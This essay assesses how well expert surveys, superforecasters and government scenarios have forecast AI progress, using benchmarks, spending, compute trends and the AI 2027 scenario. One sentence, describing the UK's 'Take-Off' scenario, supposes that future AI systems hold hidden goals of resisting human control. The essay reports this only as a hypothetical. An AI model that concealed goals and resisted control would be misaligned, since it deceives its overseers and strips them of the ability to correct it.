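Forecasts about jobs involve another step, because employers have to change how they work before better AI affects employment. In 2025 LEAP's median expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a fall of 4% or more. Murphy and colleagues contrast these forecasts with the views of company leaders. Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. When someone wrote online that AI and robots would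 replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied that the estimate was about right.

The definition of AGI can't explain this gap, since these are all forecasts about jobs. The experts' written reasons suggest that many of them expect other obstacles to limit what AI can achieve. One compared the economy to world shipping, where a blockage in the Suez Canal costs far more once trade has grown. The economy may contain thousands of similar bottlenecks that people will notice only when AI speeds up everything around them. These bottlenecks could slow changes in employment even if AI itself improves quickly, so they are a weaker reason to expect low test scores. Murphy and colleagues did not ask how much of the slowdown in hiring the experts attributed to AI, so we can't treat the 2% as a forecast of AI's effect.

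People also interpret the same history differently. One LEAP expert thought the first two and a half years after ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five. Another called recent progress "qualitatively immense" and thought it could lead to highly autonomous systems by 2030.

### How much of the spread is disagreement?

The gap between those two experts is one source of variation in a survey. Each expert is also unsure of their own answer. Murphy and colleagues measured both with a pooled distribution, which is the distribution you get by picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's own forecast. Its variance, a measure of how widely outcomes are spread around the average, divides exactly into two parts:

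Var(X) = E[Var(X | i)] + Var(E[X | i])

Here X is the outcome and i is the expert. The first term on the right is the average of the experts' own variances, which measures how unsure they are individually. The second is the variance of their average forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose one expert's average forecast is 10% and another's is 30%, and each has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 percentage points. The average of their own variances is 100. Their average forecasts are each 10 points from the midpoint of 20%, so disagreement adds another 100, for a total variance of 200.

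LEAP's results are close to this invented case. Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts.

The experts' pooled distribution for the share of US working hours that will involve generative AI in 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Individual experts' uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for the rest. On its own, individual uncertainty would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points, and disagreement about 15. These don't sum to 22 because only variances add. If all the experts came to the same average forecast but each remained as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall only to about 16 points.

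The published median for that question is 18%. The middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range runs from 9% to 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution, which combines disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty, runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The published median doesn't show any of this spread, since it would also be 18% if every expert had given that number with complete certainty.

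Disagreement between experts also accounts for more of the spread in forecasts for later years. For the same question, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance from individual uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Experts were less sure of their own forecasts for later years, but the differences between them grew faster.

The even split is an average and doesn't hold for every subject. For example, disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance in forecasts of the share of new drug sales in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI. The split also depends on the method. Most experts gave only three points of their distribution, so Murphy and colleagues had to assume a shape for the rest, including the extreme outcomes that affect variance most. The pooled distribution is a good summary of what experts believe, but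 Murphy and colleagues note that pooling forecasts this way doesn't necessarily give the most accurate forecast, so it shouldn't be read as the true probability of each outcome.

### What do the official scenarios cover?

Scenario authors, by contrast, describe several possible futures so that governments can test their plans against each one, and they usually don't say how likely each future is. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues assigns no probabilities, and the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) treats likelihood as outside its scope. Neither document is official policy. The OECD paper gives its authors' views, and the British one describes futures in which the UK government takes no new action.

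At the low end of the OECD range, progress stops soon after 2025 and the best models of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Companies still find new uses for them, but people have to supply detailed instructions and check the results. Hobbs and colleagues compare this plateau to passenger aircraft speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. At the high end, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work and can pursue broad goals over any length of time. Robots can do complex jobs in many industries but still mostly lag behind people.

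Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, most of whom expected an outcome between the paper's slow and continuing scenarios. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The majority view is the closest the paper comes to a central forecast, but it is weak evidence because so few people were interviewed.

The British range starts much higher. The Government Office for Science scores capability from 1 to 5, and even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Its five scenarios fall into three groups, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and beats experts in software and cybersecurity. It remains weak at open-ended work and still needs people to step in occasionally. In the highest scenario, Take-Off, automated AI research leads to rapid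 self-improvement. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks, and they have hidden goals of resisting human control.

Two of the five British scenarios involve slow progress, but that doesn't mean the chance of slow progress is 40%. For its original 2023 set, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations of outcomes, removed the implausible ones, and had experts vote on the remaining 13 to choose the five most diverse and informative. The new set uses the same general method, so the width of its range partly reflects a decision to include very different futures.

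The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of AI risks, doesn't provide a fully independent third range. The OECD's web page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* says the paper's four scenarios contributed to the report's safety assessment. In that paper, Hobbs and colleagues thank the report's writing team for their input. If the two documents agree that progress could stall or accelerate, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been written independently.

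### How well have the low scenarios survived 2026?

The OECD's stalled scenario, its lowest estimate, is already out of date for software. It projects that in mid-2030 models will complete four-hour tasks half the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours at that success rate in February 2026, the month Hobbs and colleagues' paper came out. The paper used evidence only up to October 2025.

The slow scenario may also be too slow. It projects a horizon of two days in mid-2030, or 48 hours of human work by the paper's count. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November was a working week, or about 40 hours. If that figure is right, AI has nearly reached the slow scenario's mid-2030 level three and a half years early. But the report is second-hand, and METR used new tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

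Other parts of the low scenarios have held up better. Models still have little ability to keep learning after training, and robots still struggle with ordinary household jobs. Progress could also stall later and at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules this out.

Nobody can properly test the British slow scenarios until after 2028, when the slowdown is supposed to begin. But one of their limits on AI may already be too low. In these scenarios, AI in 2030 supports scientific advances but is poor at producing new insights. If mathematicians confirm that a good share of the results in OpenAI's October manuscripts are correct and important, AI will have done something in 2026 that is largely beyond it in the slow scenarios for 2030.

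## How accurate were earlier forecasts made several years ahead?

The OECD paper's lowest scenario soon proved too low for software, but one case doesn't show that forecasters usually underestimate AI. A better test needs forecasts that are several years old and precise enough to score, and there are few of those.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The largest set of earlier forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts on risks to humanity. In posts written with the institute, Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. They last updated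 their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Three of these were about the best score on a benchmark, one each for MATH (high-school competition problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

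| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The benchmark figures are presumably the chances of scoring at least as high as the actual result, because the chance of any exact score would be tiny. The median domain expert expected Olympiad gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

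Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a low probability isn't necessarily a mistake. But all four of these events happened. If the questions had been independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. They were far from independent, because better language models raise scores on all four. The chance that all four happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 8.6% by the experts' figures and 2.3% by the superforecasters'. Even at that upper limit, the superforecasters did poorly, but the experts could have been unlucky.

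The experts' lead over the superforecasters also comes from a small number of people. Hadshar reports answers from only five to nine AI experts on the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement already expected fast progress in AI, so the experts may have done better because of who signed up rather than their expertise.

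### Individuals did no better than two simple rules

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

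This result is weaker support for extrapolating AI trends than it may seem, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a good forecast for the number of countries with nuclear weapons, but it would have been a terrible forecast for MATH scores after 2022. The result does fit an older one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

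Participants overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore can't explain why the same people underestimated progress in AI.

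### Steinhardt's contest

A year before the XPT, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks for the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. The median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. These forecasts surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress.

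The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 52% in June 2025. It was already 50.3% in June 2022, so models had made almost four years of expected progress in under one. The forecasters did better on MMLU, where their median forecast for June 2022 was 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In September 2024, nine months before the forecasters expected 52% on MATH, OpenAI's o1 reached about 95%.

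On one of the other two benchmarks, scores rose more slowly than the median forecast. That benchmark measured how well image classifiers cope with pictures altered slightly to fool them. The forecasters therefore didn't underestimate every kind of progress, even within machine learning.

Once forecasters had seen the jump in MATH scores, they expected more. The community median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, but the result was 69.6%, just below the middle half of the forecast (70.7% to 79.5%). For MMLU, the median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, almost exactly right. Those forecasters were looking at most a year ahead, which makes the task much easier. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reports becoming somewhat more optimistic that experts can forecast accurately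 with a little training and the right incentives.

### Milestones from the surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys include older forecasts of when AI will pass dozens of narrow milestones, as well as when machines will be able to do everything. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted in 2017 that many of the milestone dates fell within the next decade and would show how reliable the experts were. That decade is now nearly over. The table lists five milestones from the 2016 survey and the year by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of being met.

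| Milestone | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2024 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Language models could arguably do this by 2023 |
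| Write a high-school essay that gets a good grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | About 2050 | DeepSeek reported a near-perfect score on a past paper in 2025 |

AI mastered poker and translation at about the time researchers had expected, and essay writing roughly three years early. The Putnam result came about 25 years early, though a company's score on a past paper is weaker evidence than a result under contest conditions. Laundry folding came late. In 2016, researchers had expected it before translation and nearly 30 years before the Putnam, so they got the order wrong as well as the dates.

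In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment website from scratch, writing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new one, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding agents that handle 12-hour tasks in METR's tests should be able to build the website and do the fine-tuning, so at least those two milestones seem to have arrived before 2028. This is a small error at most, because a chance of at least 50% by 2028 is consistent with arrival in 2026.

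Researchers have also revised their longer forecasts sharply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Such a large change in one year suggests that respondents had little confidence in the 2164 date, but it doesn't show that 2116 is right.

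### Forecasts of spending and efficiency

Forecasters in the XPT also predicted inputs to AI, including how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Hadshar compares these forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, which put spending at $60 million in 2023. By that estimate, spending had passed the superforecasters' median a year before the deadline.

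Both groups were further off on growth. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, too slowly to double in five years. The experts' answers imply 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI's range at the time was 34% to 91%, and even that was too low for the years that followed. Epoch AI has since estimated that training costs grew 2.5x to 3.5x a year, which is an increase of 150% to 250%.

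Part of the gap is unfair to the participants because their growth rates cover 26 years, and spending can't multiply by 2.5 every year until 2050 without exceeding the size of the world economy. But that doesn't explain why their figure for 2024 was too low. The teams' written reasons show that several thought growth had already stopped. One wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or argued that a shortage of text would keep models small. One expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from early 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 35 times as much training compute.

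Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. They began with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

For algorithmic efficiency, XPT forecasters estimated how much less compute a program would need to learn to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The most recent figure at the time was a 44-fold improvement in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. Experts forecast 1.4x to 1.7x a year and superforecasters 1.2x to 1.6x, so even the highest forecast in these ranges only continued the past trend. Some teams thought that pace was too fast to last, and one considered stagnation as plausible as further growth. Hadshar's comparison gives two versions of Epoch AI's range for language and image methods together, 1.6x to 4.5x a year and 2.2x to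 5.6x. Ho and colleagues later estimated about 3x a year for language models, which is within both ranges.

The choice of question added to this error. The question was about efficiency at classifying photographs, which was easy to measure in 2022 but wasn't what mattered most for the models of 2025, so even a forecaster who answered it perfectly would have learned little about language models.

Errors in inputs like these can shift the forecast date of transformative AI by decades. In 2023 Epoch AI published a model that estimates when developers will have enough effective compute for transformative AI, which Hadshar's post defines as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs. When Hadshar replaced only the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress, the median became 2052 with the experts' figures and 2065 with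 the superforecasters'. Growth in spending made the most difference.

### How well did Cotra's 2020 inputs hold up?

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a similar model in 2020. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when somebody could afford that much. The second estimate depended on the price of computing, the willingness to spend, and algorithmic efficiency. The model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median forecast for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

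Her spending forecast was good. She guessed that the most expensive training run of 2020 had cost $2 million to $8 million and assumed that spending would reach $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, cost about half a billion dollars to train. That is roughly 60 to 250 times her figure for 2020 and about half the $1 billion she forecast. The XPT's participants had two more years of evidence and were forecasting less far ahead, but they did worse. Hadshar calls it striking that some of their forecasts were already inaccurate in 2023.

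Cotra's forecast of algorithmic efficiency was much less accurate. She started from published results for narrow tasks such as image classification, then assumed slower progress because researchers can't directly optimise a transformative model that nobody has trained. She assumed that the compute needed would halve every two years at the fastest, a fall of at most 5.7-fold in five years. Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months gives a fall of about 180-fold, some 30 times as much. That figure may overstate what better methods alone achieve, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains depend on scale. Cotra's reason for assuming slower progress seemed sensible, and she had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

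### A compute trend that broke

Some forecasts have been much too high. In "AI and Compute", published by OpenAI in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. They didn't say how long this trend would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

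Their largest run was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, which DeepMind described in October 2017. It used about 1.6×10^23 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 65 months later. On the 3.4-month trend, the largest run would by then have used

1.6×10^23 × 2^(65 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 9×10^28 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 used about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend gives a training run of nearly 10^29 FLOP in early 2023, more than 4,000 times as much. Epoch AI now projects a run of that size for 2030.

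The trend ended because it became too expensive to sustain. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5x a year. Even if chips had delivered 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on the largest run would have had to rise almost eightfold a year. Companies could do that for a while because they started from almost nothing. AlexNet, the image classifier at the start of the trend, ran on two graphics cards, and nobody can repeat the jump from two chips to thousands every few years. One XPT team, whose reasons Hadshar quotes, cited an AI Impacts calculation that the trend would require a $200 billion run by 2023 or 2024. The team's reasons also included an estimate that the largest run of 2021 would have needed to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend. GPT-3, from 2020, had cost about $4.6 million.

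AlphaGo Zero was also a poor starting point for extrapolation, because it used far more compute than other systems of its time. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew only about 2.5x a year, compared with the 4x to 5x that Epoch AI finds for notable models since 2010. Extrapolating from any record-breaking model risks the same error.

The XPT teams knew that the 2018 trend had not continued, and some of them therefore expected very little growth. They should have estimated the fastest growth that companies could afford. In 2022 the largest training runs cost tens of millions of dollars, while the biggest technology companies were investing tens of billions a year, so spending on runs could rise a hundredfold before reaching the same kind of limit.

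### Predictions from earlier decades

Researchers have made confident forecasts about AI since the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

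In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. In more than a third of them, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, and recent predictions closely resembled ones that had already failed. This suggests that predictors chose their dates more because they were a comfortable distance away than because of any knowledge of the problem.

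These old failures are only loosely relevant to a forecast for 2031, because most of the predictions gave one date with no probability and concerned a distant goal. Simon also had no record of steadily rising scores to extend, whereas a forecaster today can use years of measurements. But the old failures did influence later forecasters. One argument that Hadshar collects from the XPT is that people had made optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years without allowing for the difficulties. That was a fair argument about AGI but a bad guide to whether a language model would do better on MATH in two years.

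### Fast progress settles some questions first

Checking forecasts early can make progress look more surprising than it is. Suppose a forecaster names ten milestones in 2022 and gives 2030 as the median date for each. She is perfectly calibrated, so five happen by 2030 and five happen later. By 2026, two might have happened, both at least four years early, while none of the other eight could yet be called late. Every forecast that could be judged by then would have been too slow, even though the full set is well calibrated.

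The bias affects any question of the form "by what year?". If AI had not won Olympiad gold in 2025, for example, that question would still be open, and the XPT's record on AI would look better. The Putnam milestone has the same problem, since a forecast of 2050 can look wrong before 2050 only if the event happens early.

Questions about the value on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they resolve on schedule whether progress is fast or slow. The three XPT benchmark questions were of this kind. Leaving out the Olympiad raises the experts' average probability from 24.6% to 30%, and the superforecasters' from 9.7% to 12.2%. The benchmark results may reflect a single surprise in language models, in which case 30% is quite respectable. Steinhardt's questions also had fixed dates, but the MATH forecasts were far too low. METR's 2025 trend line was too low by a factor of more than four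 within a year. So early resolution explains only part of the pattern.

Overlap between questions is a bigger problem for anyone counting successes and failures. MATH, the Olympiad, the Putnam and FrontierMath all test mathematics, and the same few advances in language models, especially step-by-step reasoning, raised scores on all four. Four wrong forecasts on these tests may therefore reflect a failure to foresee a single advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with benchmarks that often saturate within two years of release.

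### How large is the error, and in which direction?

Dates are easier to compare as waiting times, so the next table shows how long forecasters expected to wait for each event and how long they actually waited.

| Event and forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% on MATH (Steinhardt's contest, 2021) | 4 years | 1 year |
| Olympiad gold (XPT experts, 2022) | 8 years | Under 3 years |
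| Olympiad gold (XPT superforecasters, 2022) | 13 years | Under 3 years |
| High-school essay (AI Impacts, 2016) | 10 years | About 7 years |
| Putnam (AI Impacts, 2016) | 34 years | About 9 years |
| Translation (AI Impacts, 2016) | 8 years | About 7 years |
| Folding laundry (AI Impacts, 2016) | 6 years | At least 8 years |
| World chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 39 years |

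For mathematics since 2016, expected waits were about three to five times too long. The error was much smaller for other work with language, and the expected wait for laundry was too short. The mathematics errors are the largest, but they are also the most affected by overlap and, apart from MATH, by early resolution. Cutting the expected wait by a third or a half would have improved most of the language and mathematics forecasts in the table but made the laundry forecast worse. A forecaster could reasonably apply a correction of that size to expert dates for programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answers, but the record gives no reason to apply it to robots.

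Forecasts of AI inputs have been both too high and too low. Over about five years, Cotra's spending forecast was twice the actual figure, her forecast of efficiency gains was about 30 times too low, and the extended trend from "AI and Compute" was more than 4,000 times too high. A tenfold range in each direction around a five-year projection of effective compute would have been too narrow to cover two of these three errors.

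None of this settles whether forecasts of AGI are too early or too late. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. Participants also forecast when a single system will pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person, and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. If such a system appears by 2031, these forecasts will also have been too slow. If it doesn't, the question will stay open, and it will take decades to confirm the 2060 forecast.

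## Have recent one-year forecasts done better?

Less can change in one year than in four, so one-year forecasts should be more accurate than the ones people made in 2021 and 2022. They also resolve quickly, and several sets have resolved since reasoning models appeared. Most of the earlier forecasters did not foresee those models.

One of these sets comes from a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people took part, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Respondents were self-selected, as Metaculus forecasters are, and most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, reports that 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Respondents expected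 fast progress, and half thought that AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

### What the forecasters expected of 2025

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
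| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the actual result, but most of the forecasters answered after OpenAI announced, while the survey was open, that its o3 model had scored about 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) describes a ranking in which 275 people had answered after the announcement and 138 before it. Two-thirds of them could therefore have known about more than half of the rise from 2% to 40.7%. Those who answered before the announcement did much worse. Their median forecast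 for the end of 2025 was below the score o3 had already reached by the end of 2024.

The RE-Bench forecast was also very close, though the outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high. Some forecasters expected fast progress because companies tune their models to this benchmark, and others because scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Some may also have started from too high a number, the 71.7% OpenAI had announced for o3. AI Digest did not count that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best single-attempt score that December was 62%.

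Faulty problems may also have held the scores down. An audit by OpenAI suggests a maximum score near 84%, below the median forecast. Epoch AI had doubted this explanation in its earlier analysis of the survey, because other researchers had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Many forecasters thought companies would not publish high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. AI Digest also gave forecasters an outdated record of 35% as the starting value, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Adding the predicted 27-point gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, still ten points too low.

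AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though forecasters had given that only a 30% chance. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, which made a question about persuasion unanswerable, so AI Digest dropped it. AI Digest at first expected to drop the weapons question too.

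### Why was revenue so far above the forecast?

Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. Some may have forecast the total for the year instead of annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error, because the survey materials gave annualised figures, and anyone who multiplied those by a growth rate would have got an annualised answer.

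The starting value was again too old. Most of the $4.7 billion was an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the three companies' combined revenue was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion for December 2025 matches what would have happened if revenue had kept growing at its pace from August to December 2024, about 2.5x a year. Instead, revenue grew about 4.8x in 2025.

These forecasts failed differently from the XPT's, whose forecasters often expected less progress than the existing trend implied. Many of AI Digest's forecasters did extrapolate the trend, usually at 2x to 3x a year, but then it changed. The group also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, so it did not underestimate every effect of AI.

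People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect human-level AI to arrive late and still expect fast progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. He disagrees with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards it.

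### How fast is AI moving compared with AI 2027?

The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

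OpenAI's market value is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, until October. By that rough count, its value rose at a third of the predicted pace.

The group put the overall pace at about 65%. It averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and the group didn't want those to dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

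OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, except possibly for the largest training run. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its competitors, instead of the predicted three to nine.

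The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of their choices affect the result. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error and showed a steeper path.

The score for research speed-up was 17%. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this is mostly because the group revised its estimate of the starting level. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. AI had sped up research during 2025, and the AI Futures Project says the low grade is arguably too harsh.

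The group judged most of its predictions without numbers to be on pace, but such predictions are easier to meet. It admits that one long passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true in April 2025. One reader asked how the group could grade its prediction about the leading company's margin without saying which company was leading.

Other forecasters who grade themselves face the same difficulty. The annual State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions for the next year and later grades them as hits, partial hits or misses. Of the ten from 2025, it counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses, a score of 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits count half. Over all 69 predictions since 2018, the same two scores are 48% and 57%. The report attributes misses mostly to timing. For example, the 2023 edition predicted that somebody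 would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was too early.

### Two revisions to the grade

*AI 2027* placed full coding automation about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, full coding automation would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and arrive in late 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved both dates back further, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

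By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. That range implies full coding automation between about March and October 2027, with no allowance for slower growth.

In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling, and the public ECI trend doesn't show one, but METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released.

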